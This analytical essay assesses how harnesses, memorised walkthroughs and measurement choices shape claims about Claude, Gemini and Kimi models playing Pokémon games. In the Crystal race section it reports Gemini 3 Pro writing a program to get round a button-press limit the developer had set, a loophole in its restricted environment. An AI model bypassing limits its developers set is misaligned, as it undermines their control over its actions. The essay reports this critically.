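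In a less conspicuous change, Hershey let the model press the A button several times in one step during conversations and menus. Victory Road is full of random battles, and running away from each one now took fewer steps. That left more of the context window for the boulder puzzle Claude had been working on when the battle began. The commenter who raised this thought it mattered more than the zoom tool, but admitted that its effect was hard to estimate.

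Other changes over the year made the harness weaker. Earlier versions included:

- a critic, known as "Critic Claude"
- hints to help Claude interpret what was on the screen
- more general advice in the standing instructions
- limits on memory files and button presses, intended to prevent mistakes

Hershey had removed all of these supports by the time Opus 4.7 won, which makes it hard to attribute the win simply to a stronger harness. However, it is unclear which of them Opus 4.6 still had, so the net change between the two models' harnesses is uncertain.

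The limit on button presses shows why the changes can't be added up into a single score. Long lists of presses help a model that reads the screen well and hurt one that doesn't, so removing the limit could slow Claude 3.7 Sonnet down and speed Opus 4.7 up. Anthropic describes a similar case with another of its agents. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as its context window filled, so Anthropic had the harness clear the context. Opus 4.5 didn't wrap up early, which made the fix unnecessary.

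### How the step charts smooth the story

Viewers on Reddit recorded the step at which each run reached each milestone, and the community drew charts from such records. In the chart in Bradshaw's 2026 post, every line only rises. One commenter wondered how this was possible, because players can do many of the game's events in different orders.

Opus 4.5's visit to Erika's gym shows the difficulty. It got to the gym, failed, completed the Team Rocket Hideout, and came back for the badge. If a chart lists the badge below the Hideout, the line for this run should jump to the Hideout and then drop back down. There are several ways to get rid of the drop, and each one changes the story:

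- **Plot the furthest event so far.** The line stays at the Hideout when Claude wins the badge, so for thousands of steps the chart gives Claude credit for a badge that it doesn't have.
- **Wait until all the earlier events are complete.** The line stays flat for about 21,000 steps and then rises by two events at once. Claude appears to have spent all that time on the gym and none on the Hideout.
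- **Reorder the events to match the run.** This works for one line, but a second model that did things in another order will now have a line that falls.

The commenter plotted the raw records instead, placing each dungeon at the step when Claude first entered it. Far more often than earlier models, Opus 4.7 entered a dungeon, left to complete one or more other tasks, and came back to finish it. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, for example, it left to get Flash, a move that lights up dark caves. Flash would help a human player, but the harness already marked the tunnel's walkable tiles, so the trip gained Claude nothing.

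Opus 4.7's readiness to try something else helped it escape dead ends within a single puzzle. Across the whole game, the same habit made it waste steps walking between places that it could have finished one at a time. The smooth chart doesn't show this change in behaviour, which is substantial for anyone interested in how agents manage long projects.

The horizontal axis also became less reliable, because Opus 4.7 could send longer lists of button presses, so one of its steps might cover the same distance as several of Opus 4.6's. The same commenter guessed that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even where it took fewer steps. Counting presses would correct for the longer lists but ignore the reasoning before each list, which accounts for most of the cost.

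The total length of the winning run is uncertain. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post that checks earlier predictions about AI, puts it at about 112,000 steps. Bradshaw and the friend give the same rounded figure for Opus 4.5's time in the Cinnabar Mansion alone, so this may be a mix-up.

Several readers of *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* asked how the older models would do in the newest harness. A reply under the post said nobody knew for certain, because a full game takes too long and costs too much to repeat for every version. One reader proposed testing the harness changes on a simpler task instead.

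## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on Pokémon Blue and Crystal

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, a year before any Claude model finished Pokémon Red. It played on Gemini Plays Pokémon, a public stream that Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, had started five weeks earlier. On his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang writes that he chose Blue because Claude was already playing Red and Blue was the first Pokémon game he had played.

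Zhang soon ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through Blue a second time. In late 2025 he raced it against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on Pokémon Crystal. The race is much better evidence about the models themselves than the two Blue runs are, because both models used the same harness, whereas the harness changed between the Blue runs.

### Two runs of Pokémon Blue

During the first run, Zhang was still building the harness and changed it whenever Gemini ran into trouble. He kept it fixed for the second run, which used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

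| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 28 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental, 25 March | Preview, 6 May |
| Harness | Changed during the run | Fixed |
| Steps to finish | About 106,500 | About 36,800 |
| Hours to finish | 813 | 406.5 |
| Attempts at the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Seafoam Islands | Skipped | Crossed |

The second run needed about a third of the steps but half the hours, because each step took about 40 seconds instead of 27. The newer version may have reasoned for longer, used its helpers more often or waited for slower servers. Whether measured in steps or hours, the gain reflects several other changes as well as the newer model.

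The biggest of these was the harness. In the first run, Gemini played most of the game before the harness reached its final form. Zhang added the helper for boulder puzzles only after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road without it and slowed down on the third. The second run had the helper from the start. The first run's total therefore includes many hours Gemini spent on problems Zhang later fixed.

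Zhang also changed the standing instructions. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini mixed up the two versions and, according to *Gemini 2.5*, spent "many, many hours" looking for the Tea. For the second run, Zhang instructed the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. According to Google's report, this at least partly worked, but it may have slowed the model in a few places where its knowledge was right.

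Some of the differences favoured the first run. Only the second run had to cross the Seafoam Islands, where the boulder puzzles are spread over five floors. On the second run, Gemini also reached the Elite Four with a weaker team and needed seven tries to beat them and the Champion. After some of the defeats it spent hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight back to the Elite Four. It also bought Full Heal to restore its team's health, although the item only cures conditions such as poison. Gemini correctly explains what the item does when asked directly.

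Luck must also account for part of the gap. A player who runs out of steps in the Safari Zone has to pay again and start over, so a few good or bad turns early on could explain the difference between 17 attempts and five.

The threefold gain is good evidence that the whole system improved between March and June, but it gives no usable estimate of how much the newer model contributed. Estimating that would require running the March version in the finished harness or the May version in the early one, and Google's report describes neither experiment.

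Google's report includes a fairer comparison, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both played with the same harness and the same first Pokémon, and Pro progressed faster. Flash often failed to find even fairly simple paths. The path-finder and the critic were copies of whichever model was playing, so this is a reasonable test of the model in all its roles, but not of the player alone. Because both models are from the same generation, the result shows that the model matters but doesn't measure progress over time.

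### What the harness did for Gemini

Zhang's harness drew a grid over each screenshot and recorded on the text map how often the character had visited each square. Gemini kept three ranked goals, plus lists for preparation, exploration and contingency plans. Zhang wrote detailed advice into the instructions, including a reminder to use Surf on a long route that crosses water.

Zhang instructed the path-finder to simulate a search algorithm in writing and check the resulting path against the map. It often reasoned over more than 100,000 tokens and found routes of up to 50 moves, or 150 in an extreme case. It solved a floor of spinning tiles in the Team Rocket Hideout on its first attempt. Several Claude models got stuck in that building for months, but they had to recognise the tiles on the screen, whereas Gemini's map labelled them in text.

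The boulder helper's instructions explained how boulders move and how to check a solution. Gemini wrote most of the instructions for both helpers, so they count only partly as human help. Zhang still decided that the model needed a boulder helper and chose when to add it.

When Gemini's Pokémon were low on health, its reasoning would repeatedly state that it had to heal or escape, and it stopped using its path-finding helper for long stretches. Viewers of the stream learned to recognise these episodes. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the quality of the model's reasoning also seemed to fall during them, though this is based on watching the stream and not on a measurement.

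The harness sometimes made the game harder. On Cycling Road, a slope pulls the character south, and two squares are blocked on every side except the north. A human who strayed onto one could escape by pressing buttons quickly, but the harness put a delay between presses. Gemini spent four hours trying to escape one of these squares before it thought of using Fly, a move its team already had that carries the player to any town they have visited. Google's report treats this as strong evidence of reasoning, because the trap can't occur in normal play and no walkthrough could have explained it. The argument is sound for this incident, though Gemini was slow to find the solution.

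### Was it cheating?

Viewers accused Zhang of cheating so often that he responded on his page. He argued that his interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and decision-making and gave no directions for particular areas such as Mt. Moon. He admitted one exception, the hint about the key in the Team Rocket Hideout. He had considered giving Gemini an outside walkthrough but decided it would be unfair. He also pointed out that Claude's harness had gone through similar changes before its stream began, when nobody could watch.

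The last point is fair, since Hershey had worked on Claude's harness for months before the public saw it. Part of the difference was that Zhang did the same work in the open. His claim that the help was general is less convincing. A helper that knows the rules of boulder puzzles is useful in only a few places in the game, and Zhang added it while Gemini was stuck in one of them. The Decoder reports that he also limited Gemini's use of items for escaping from dungeons. That restriction removed a bad habit the model had failed to correct, though it didn't reveal a solution.

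For the second run, Zhang promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, which he said might take weeks to establish. In that case, he would fix the harness and restart the game. The run originally began on 17 May, but he restarted it once, five days later, so that Gemini could start alongside Claude Opus 4. He made minor improvements to the harness at the same time.

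These rules address most of the complaints about live intervention. But the model still had help during the run, because the harness already included everything Zhang had learned from the first run. It is uncertain whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have finished Blue without that support, and The Decoder doubted that the system would have worked nearly as well.

### How Google used the result

Google's executives promoted the stream well before Gemini finished the game. In April 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, posted that Gemini had earned its fifth badge. He added that the "next best model only has 3 so far, though with a different agent harness", referring to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replied with a joke that the company was working on "API, Artificial Pokémon Intelligence". When Gemini won, Pichai wrote, "What a finish! Gemini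 2.5 Pro just completed Pokémon Blue!" BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* includes both men's posts.

Kilpatrick's caveat was accurate, but it undermined the comparison it qualified. Gemini had a map of every area it had explored and a helper that could plan routes across it. Claude had no such map, and its path-finding tool worked only within the current screen. A two-badge lead under those conditions doesn't show which model was better. The forum post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* also notes that Zhang was still adjusting his harness during the run. Zhang asked people not to treat the project as a benchmark, since the two models had different tools and received different information. He had built his harness partly because he thought Claude's had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

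Pichai's post about the victory mentioned only the model, but press coverage added some of the context. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reported that an independent engineer had run the experiment and that Gemini played with "some light developer intervention". "Light" understates the intervention, because the developer was still building the harness during the run.

Google was more careful in its technical report than its executives had been. The chart of the two Blue runs labels the first the development run and the second the autonomous one, and the text describes the model's trouble reading the screen and its fixation on false beliefs. Google also plotted steps, not just hours, and warned that other developers may define a step differently. The report still presents the stream mainly as an example of what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do, and a reader who looked only at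 the chart's two lines could easily mistake the gap between them for progress in the model.

Google's interest in the project continued. Zhang was independent when he ran the Blue games, but by May 2026 he was a lead author of *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about game-playing harnesses with a Google DeepMind researcher among its co-authors. The paper's later account of the Blue games therefore comes from a team with a connection to Google.

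### Letting the model write its own tools

Zhang next had Gemini play Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, and it finished the game on hard mode in August 2025. He replaced the hand-written path-finder and boulder helper with general tools that let Gemini make its own. Gemini could now define helpers with its own instructions, write and run short programs, and edit a notepad.

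The model used these tools heavily, especially against the Elite Four. It faced the first of the four trainers 18 times and beat the Champion on its fourth attempt. Between defeats it kept rewriting the instructions for a battle helper, sometimes adding more and more rules and sometimes discarding most of them and starting again. By the end it had a main helper that passed separate questions to smaller checks. *Continual Harness* counts these revisions but doesn't show that each one improved the play, and the only firm evidence of their quality is that Gemini eventually won.

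Tools that Gemini wrote for itself could also fail in new ways. On 29 August 2025, Gemini was trying to fly to a power plant and kept overshooting the right line in a menu. It deleted an existing tool and wrote a new one to handle the menu. The new tool worked only when called in one exact format, and Gemini used a different format. It had also written itself a note to trust the tool's output. The resulting loop lasted 1,003 steps, or about three and a half hours.

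This change makes later comparisons both fairer and harder to interpret. Zhang no longer had to guess which obstacles would need a helper, so the harness contained less of his own knowledge of the game. But two models that begin with the same harness may have very different tools after a few thousand steps, so a comparison between them also measures how well each one makes tools.

### The race on Pokémon Crystal

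Zhang started the Crystal race the day after publishing his first impressions of Gemini 3 Pro, according to his write-up, *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Both models began a new game with the same harness. To meet all of Zhang's goals, a model had to win sixteen badges, beat the Elite Four and the Champion, and then defeat Red, a hidden final opponent.

Gemini 3 Pro did all of this in 17 days. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, the model used 1.88 billion tokens and didn't lose a battle. It gave the name “Operation Zombie Phoenix” to its plan for the seven-hour fight with Red.

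Secondary reports disagree about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro finished. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that it had only four badges. According to a news item by Diakov, both models finished, Gemini 3 Pro after 24,178 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro after 42,108. The four-badge account is almost certainly right, because it includes a projection that Gemini 2.5 Pro would need 69 days to finish, which would be unnecessary if the run were complete.

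The figure of 42,108 is probably the number of steps Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken when Gemini 3 Pro finished. Over 17 days, that would be about 103 steps an hour, close to the 91 an hour it averaged on its second run of Blue. If so, Diakov mistook the end of the line on Zhang's chart for the end of the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken far more steps than Gemini 3 Pro and won a quarter as many badges.

Much of the gap arose at the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower where the player must drop through a hole in the floor to progress. Gemini 3 Pro at first avoided the holes as dangerous, but after ruling out the safer options, it stepped into one and went on to clear the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of wrong assumptions. Karten and colleagues report that it took 16,403 steps to obtain the Fog Badge, normally the fourth in the game. That is more than two-thirds of the steps Gemini 3 Pro needed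 for all of Crystal.

Gemini 3 Pro also made better use of the screen. In the eighth gym, the player pushes boulders through holes, and the game-state text didn't show which ones had already fallen. The model made no progress until it checked the screenshot and saw that the boulders were down. It also estimated opponents' remaining health from the screen, because the text didn't include it. During the first run of Blue, Gemini 2.5 Pro had played about as well without images as with them. These examples suggest an improvement in vision, and they are more informative than the badge count because they show what the newer model did differently.

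The newer model was also more inventive with its tools. The harness didn't allow the long series of button presses needed to name a Pokémon, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program that sent them all at once. Quantum Zeitgeist presents this as engineering, while *Continual Harness* calls it a loophole in the restricted environment where the model's programs ran. The workaround did no harm in a game, but it bypassed a limit the developer had set, and a badge chart would show it only as saved steps.

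Gemini 3 Pro still made elementary mistakes. It assumed that the dial of an in-game radio moved left and right, and wasted hours before it checked and found that the dial moved up and down. It often noticed that it should change the order of its team but put this off until a battle had begun. A switch puzzle in the Goldenrod Underground took days, even though the agent made a careful table in its notes of how the switches affected the doors, because it had skipped a conversation that contained the missing hint.

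### Twice as fast, or eight times?

Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Gemini 3 Pro was at least twice as fast as Gemini 2.5 Pro and may have been eight times as fast. The two figures measure different things. The first two rows below cover the part of the game that both models completed, and the last two depend on the projection for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the comparison covers | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ratio |
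|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to shared early milestones | About half as many | | About 2 |
| Tokens to shared early milestones | About 60% fewer | | About 2.5 |
| Days to finish the game | 17 | 69, projected | About 4 |
| Tokens to finish the game | 1.88 billion | More than 15 billion, projected | About 8 |

The "twice as fast" claim matches the number of steps the two models took to reach the same early milestones. It is firmer than the "eight times" claim because both models reached those milestones. "Eight times" is the ratio of 15 billion tokens to 1.88 billion, but Gemini 2.5 Pro never used 15 billion tokens.

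The projection is close to what simple proportion would give. Gemini 2.5 Pro won four of the sixteen badges in 17 days, so at the same rate it would need 68 days to win them all. If the token figure was scaled up in the same way, Gemini 2.5 Pro had used about 3.75 billion tokens by the time Gemini 3 Pro finished, twice as many as Gemini 3 Pro. Scaling from four badges to sixteen multiplies that difference by four, making it eightfold.

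The eightfold figure is best read as a rough guess about a run that didn't happen. The calculation treats every badge as equally difficult, the same mistake as reading an evenly spaced milestone chart as a measure of ability. It also assumes that Gemini 2.5 Pro would keep losing time as it had at the lighthouse. If that was an unusually bad stretch, the 69-day estimate is too long. The model might also have met a later obstacle that it could never pass, in which case no multiple would describe the gap.

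Another reason days are a poor unit here is that Google's servers for Gemini 3 Pro were often overloaded. Zhang wrote that this caused "long spans of downtime" that affected Gemini 2.5 Pro much less. Gemini 3 Pro averaged only about 59 steps an hour over the 17 days. With equally reliable servers it would have finished sooner, so comparing days understates its lead. Steps and tokens avoid this problem because they don't accumulate while a model waits.

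Nobody has published the actual cost of the race. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a Hacker News thread started by the user alphabetting, one reader put the cost of Gemini 3 Pro's run at $22,560. The reader multiplied 1.88 billion tokens by $12 per million, the price for text that the model writes. At about 78,000 tokens a step, most of the total must have been instructions, maps and past events that the harness sent to the model. Such input is cheaper, so the true cost was probably far lower.

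### What the shared harness controls for

The Crystal race is the best controlled of the developers' comparisons. Both models played the same game over the same days, with the same information, instructions and starting tools. In Hershey's public runs of Claude and Zhang's two Blue runs, the harness changed along with the model, and Anthropic did not say that it had kept the harness fixed for its February 2025 chart.

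Zhang had also developed the harness over months of watching Gemini 2.5 models play. If it was tailored to any model's habits, it should have favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still lost badly. The harness is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The size of the gap may still depend on the harness, and the race compared the two models under only one kind. When models have to write their own tools, those that write good ones have an advantage. In *Continual Harness*, a similar design reduced costs for the strongest Gemini model tested on Pokémon Emerald but hurt the weakest, Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite reached 20% of the milestones with a very simple harness, but between 3% and 13% when it had to build and revise its own helpers. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model than Flash-Lite, but it could well have done better on Crystal with the ready-made path-finder it had used on Blue.

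Each model also played only once, as a reader in the Hacker News thread objected. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen through a hole in the lighthouse early on, its line on the chart would have looked very different. A second run might change the ratio a great deal, but it is unlikely to change which model did better. Gemini 3 Pro was already about twice as efficient at the early milestones, and it won sixteen badges while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four.

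Other readers suspected that Google had trained the new model on Pokémon. Google's chief executive had publicly celebrated the earlier runs, and many detailed accounts of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were online. One reader asked how much of the improvement came from memorising those accounts. Another replied that Gemini 3 Pro had also improved sharply on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed so that memorised answers don't help. That result makes a general improvement more likely but doesn't rule out special training on the game.

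Zhang had instructed both models to rely on what they observed and not on what they remembered. To check the effect, he asked Gemini about the Goldenrod switch puzzle in a separate conversation. It gave the right solution more often than not, though it had struggled with the puzzle for days on the stream. The instruction apparently suppressed some memorised knowledge, at least on that puzzle. It can't remove the knowledge, and readers of the thread argued over whether the model was merely acting as if it didn't know. One suggested that a better test would be to edit the game so that the switches had a different solution, which would make a model do worse only if it relied on memory.

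### Gemini 3 with less help

In spring 2025, models with almost no help struggled to leave the bedroom where the game begins. *Continual Harness* tests how much that had changed a year later. In its simplest set-up, the model receives a screenshot, a text map of the squares on and just beyond the screen, and a general instruction. It has no notes, helpers or path-finding tool.

With this set-up, Gemini 3 Pro reached 98% of the 31 milestones up to the third gym of Pokémon Emerald in a typical 24-hour run, at a cost of about $215. When it could also build and revise its own tools, it typically reached all of them for about $130. Each figure is the median of at least three runs. For this model and this part of the game, a better harness mainly made progress cheaper. Zhang had thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, needed the extra help to finish Blue at all.

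The simple set-up still supplied the text map, which spares the model most of the work of reading the screen. The test also ends at the third of eight gyms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in Pokémon Red fifteen months before a Claude model finished the game.

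## Claude Fable 5 on Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone

Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed while seeing the game only through screenshots. Anthropic announced this at the model's launch on 9 June 2026, about a month after Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red with the help of several tools. FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red for the Game Boy Advance. The region, story and gym leaders are nearly the same, so finishing either game means passing much the same milestones.

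The launch page covers the result in one sentence and a 52-second time-lapse video. Anthropic wrote that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools in their harnesses, while Fable 5 beat it "with a minimal, vision-only harness". According to the video's caption, Fable 5 had no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information.

### The same milestone with less help

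Anthropic's February 2025 chart showed how far each model got. Once Opus 4.7 had beaten the Champion, such a chart was saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models because they all passed. Fable 5 could only match Opus 4.7 on that measure, so Anthropic reported how little help Fable 5 had needed.

Hershey had wanted to measure this from the start, and told Engadget in 2025 that he aimed to get as close as he could to a model that plays with no preparation or guidance. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* similarly argues that the runs with the least help are the best test of progress in the models themselves.

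If Fable 5 got further than older models with less help, the gain can't be due to a more generous harness, which could explain Gemini's faster second run of Pokémon Blue. This assumes that the parts missing from the harness were useful, but some of them, like the old instructions that Hershey deleted, may have held newer models back.

Performance without help is also less relevant to anyone who wants to use an agent, because companies will normally give it the best harness they can build.

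### The missing details

Anthropic published no code or standing instructions for the run and didn't say how many steps, tokens, hours, dollars or attempts it took. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists dozens of capability tests, but Pokémon isn't one of them.

The number of steps matters because a model can pass many obstacles by wandering for long enough, as Opus 4.5 did in Silph Co. Finishing FireRed in 20,000 steps would be much stronger evidence of skill than finishing it in 500,000. Success on the first attempt would also be stronger evidence than one success in twenty attempts.

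"Minimal" could also describe several harnesses. Fable 5 must have had notes, summaries or both, but Anthropic doesn't describe them. The standing instructions could have included general advice without contradicting the caption.

Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models that struggled, or say what tools they had or where they got stuck. The public stream used Pokémon Red, so it doesn't show those runs. Results on Red are a poor substitute because FireRed runs on the Game Boy Advance, whose larger screen and full colour probably make doors, trees and ledges easier to recognise.

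### Hu's run to the first badge

A month after the launch, Qingze Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, tried to reproduce the result. Hu, a Pokémon fan who had already built a small harness, inferred what Anthropic's might look like from the video caption, the starter harness that Hershey had released and Anthropic's writing about harness design. Hu's harness has about 800 lines of code and follows four rules:

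- Each turn, the model receives one screenshot and its own notes.
- Its only tool for playing the game is one that presses buttons.
- Every 20 turns, the model writes a summary that replaces the conversation so far, while its notes carry over unchanged.
- The standing instructions tell the model not to rely on what it remembers about Pokémon games.

Where Anthropic gave no details, Hu tried to choose the harder option, and argues that any wrong guess therefore made the test stricter. This is true of most of the choices, but the standing instructions may be an exception. They run to about 350 words, and Hu wrote parts of them in response to earlier failures. For example, Hu added a rule to treat notes as guesses after a small model wrote that no direction worked and then acted on that note for more than 1,800 turns. Anthropic's harness may have had no such rule.

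Hu ran Fable 5 once, on 13 July 2026, using a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. The run stopped at a preset limit of 2,000 turns, after six and three-quarter hours.

| Milestone | Turn | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| First Pokémon chosen, rival beaten | 72 | $1.58 |
| Parcel delivered to Professor Oak | 278 | $7.24 |
| First wild Pokémon caught | 313 | $8.34 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
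| Second wild Pokémon caught, in the forest | 1,157 | $40.71 |
| Pewter City reached | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First Pokémon evolves during the gym | 1,494 | $53.87 |
| Boulder Badge won from Brock | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| Run stopped on Route 3 | 2,000 | $73.50 |

The early turn numbers are approximate. In the log excerpts Hu quotes, the model had just chosen its Pokémon at turn 78 and had not yet battled its rival.

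Even so, this was a fast start compared with the models in *Research Notes*, which had struggled just to leave the bedroom. After Fable 5 bumped into a ledge on Route 1, it found the gap, noted that ledges can only be crossed downwards, and had no more trouble with them. It was much slower in Viridian Forest, where it took another 702 turns to reach Pewter City after beating the trainers, 39% of all the turns it needed for the badge.

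### From one badge to eight

Hu concludes that finishing the game at this pace is "a budget question, not a capability question", and estimates that it would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars. The estimate depends heavily on how one measures the distance covered. Hu's posts contain enough figures for three versions:

| How much of the game the run covered | Turns to finish | Cost to finish |
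|---|---|---|
| One badge of eight, in 1,785 turns | About 14,000 | About $520 |
| 2.5 to 3 hours of a 25-hour human playthrough | 17,000 to 20,000 | $610 to $735 |
| 19 minutes of 25 hours on the game's own clock | About 158,000 | About $5,800 |

Hu bases the estimate on the game's clock, but that ratio gives far more than tens of thousands of turns. The clock also seems unreliable, because it should have advanced by nearly seven hours if, as Hu writes, the game kept running while the model was thinking.

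All three versions assume a steady pace, but neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor Opus 4.5 kept one. A good start therefore doesn't mean that a model would finish the game if given enough money. Hu's run never reached the locked doors, switches and boulder puzzles that stopped earlier models.

Hu confirmed that Fable 5 can read the screen well enough to explore, fight and win a badge without coordinates or a path-finding tool, which removes one reason to doubt Anthropic's account. The evidence for the other seven badges and the win over the Champion still comes from Anthropic's own run.

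### Errands written down in advance

Hu was ready to publish the run as a simple success, but then read the model's reasoning from start to finish. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. It also wrote that it would then have to go north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel at the shop and take it back to the professor. The game hadn't yet mentioned any of this. The shop clerk handed over the parcel 141 turns later, at turn 219.

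Later, the model identified an opponent as the boy on Route 3 who has a well-known line about shorts, and tried to recall which Pokémon he uses. It also used English names for towns and characters throughout, although the screen showed them in Chinese.

A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached a decision, so its remarks about "recalling" something are weak evidence that it did. The note about the parcel is much stronger evidence, because the model wrote the item's name before it had appeared on screen.

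Fable 5 did all this despite an instruction, under the heading "CRITICAL RULE", not to rely on memorised knowledge. Hu doesn't consider this disobedience. The model treated its memories as predictions until the screen confirmed them, and it needs some prior knowledge even to recognise a dialogue box or a health bar. As with Gemini on Crystal, the instruction couldn't remove what the model already knew.

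Hu concludes that Anthropic's statement is accurate because it concerns the harness, not whether the model already knew the game. But Hu thinks readers will imagine a model finding its way through an unfamiliar world. In Hu's account, Fable 5 recalled the overall route from memory and used the screen to carry it out, so the result doesn't predict how the model would do in a game it hasn't memorised.

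### Sapphire and the wording of the instructions

Hu repeated the experiment on 7 August with Pokémon Sapphire, which is set in a different region. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the model won its first badge at about turn 1,110, at a cost of $50.23. The run ended after 2,000 turns and $93.87, with the model in front of the second gym leader and a battle plan in its notes.

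The model again described events before they happened. Before it entered a forest, it predicted a fight with a villain and a scene with a researcher. It was less accurate about details, and until the end it called the game Pokémon Ruby, the companion version, in its notes.

In Sapphire, Fable 5 needed 38% fewer turns for its first badge than in FireRed. Hu attributes this mainly to two changes in the harness. The July instructions had told the model what to record in its notes and advised it to send one to five button presses at a time. For Sapphire, Hu let the model organise its notes as it liked and removed the advice about presses. The notes grew by about a third, and the average turn went from 3.34 presses to 4.26. Multiplying these averages by the number of turns gives an estimate of about 6,000 presses for the FireRed badge and 4,700 for the Sapphire one, a drop of only 21%. Much of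 the apparent speed-up therefore came from putting more presses into each turn. It is unclear whether the notes explain the rest, because the game had changed too.

The wording of the notes rule may have mattered more for Kimi K3, a cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, K3 played FireRed once under each version of the rule. Under the old rule, it rewrote its notes 160 times, and one rewrite left out that it had already delivered the parcel. It walked back to the first town to repeat the errand and lost about 470 turns. The new rule warned that anything left out would be forgotten, and in that run K3 marked the errand as finished and moved on. With only one run per rule, luck could explain the difference. Still, a harness that shows the model only screenshots can help it a good deal through its instructions.

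### Memory as a rival explanation

Memorised knowledge raises a milestone count mainly by reducing search. Suppose only one of four places moves the story forward, and trying each one takes 200 steps. A player who knows the right place needs 200 steps, while one who tries them in random order needs 500 on average. After 30 such choices, the first player has used 6,000 steps and the second about 15,000, even if both are equally good at seeing, moving and fighting. With the same step limit, the first player will have more badges.

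Walkthroughs are especially useful for this kind of test because their writers organise them around the milestones that the charts count, explaining where to go for the next badge and which item to fetch first. If newer models recall walkthroughs in more detail than older ones, a rise in milestones reached will partly reflect better recall.

One could reply that older models had read the same walkthroughs and still failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could name the gym leaders but kept getting stuck in Mt. Moon. In 2025, *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* treated a model's knowledge of the game from training as separate from its vision, and the model was supposed to mostly distrust its vision. The harness also had a path-finding tool, but the models still played poorly.

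In a more recent example, Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, K3 predicted that a shop clerk would give it the parcel, just as Fable 5 had. But it didn't know whether the professor's laboratory was to the north or the south, and after almost 2,000 actions it was still in Viridian Forest without a badge. Hu takes this as a sign that detailed memory of the map makes a large difference. That may be true, but K3 also differs from Fable 5 in other ways that could explain the result.

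Access to walkthroughs isn't enough to finish the game, but that doesn't show that Fable 5 could have finished without them. A remembered direction such as "leave town by the north exit" is useless to a model that can't identify its location or which way is open. Better vision would make such knowledge usable for the first time, so vision and remembered walkthroughs could both explain the result. If so, Fable 5 did improve on earlier Claude models, but its lead would be smaller in a game its training data didn't cover.

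Better recall of the game is harder to rule out as a reason for Fable 5's success. To test whether Fable 5 remembers more than models from other companies, Hu proposes a quiz on obscure facts about FireRed, such as which Pokémon the boy on Route 3 uses first. It would also be useful to give the quiz to older Claude models, because if Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.7 answered as well as Fable 5, better recall would be unlikely to explain the newer model's success.

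### Games without a walkthrough

As a first control, Hu used the same harness to run Fable 5 on Pokémon Crystal, again in Chinese. Fable 5 restarted several times over 763 turns and failed all three times it tried to cross the first road. Hu attributes the failure to the model's vaguer memory of Crystal's region. But Crystal is an older game with coarser graphics, so poor vision is at least as plausible an explanation.

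The next test, by Hu in *The Brave Wanderer*, was better because it used *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game released in January 2026 with few if any guides. The game reuses places from FireRed, so unfamiliar graphics are unlikely to explain a poor result.

| Model and game | Position after about 2,000 turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, FireRed | One badge, on Route 3 | $73.50 |
| Fable 5, Sapphire | One badge, facing the second gym leader | $93.87 |
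| Fable 5, Team Rocket Edition | Partway through the first mission | $113.44 |
| Kimi K3, FireRed | No badge, in Viridian Forest | $16.60 |

Hu estimates that a human would take 40 to 60 minutes to get as far as Fable 5 did in the fan-made game, and 2.5 to 3 hours to match its progress in FireRed. Fable 5 wrote 80% more text per turn in the fan-made game than in FireRed, and used the word "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264. It walked past a Pokémon Center at turn 456 and couldn't find it again when a character later sent it there. It still learned the menus and won a rematch that it had planned for in its notes.

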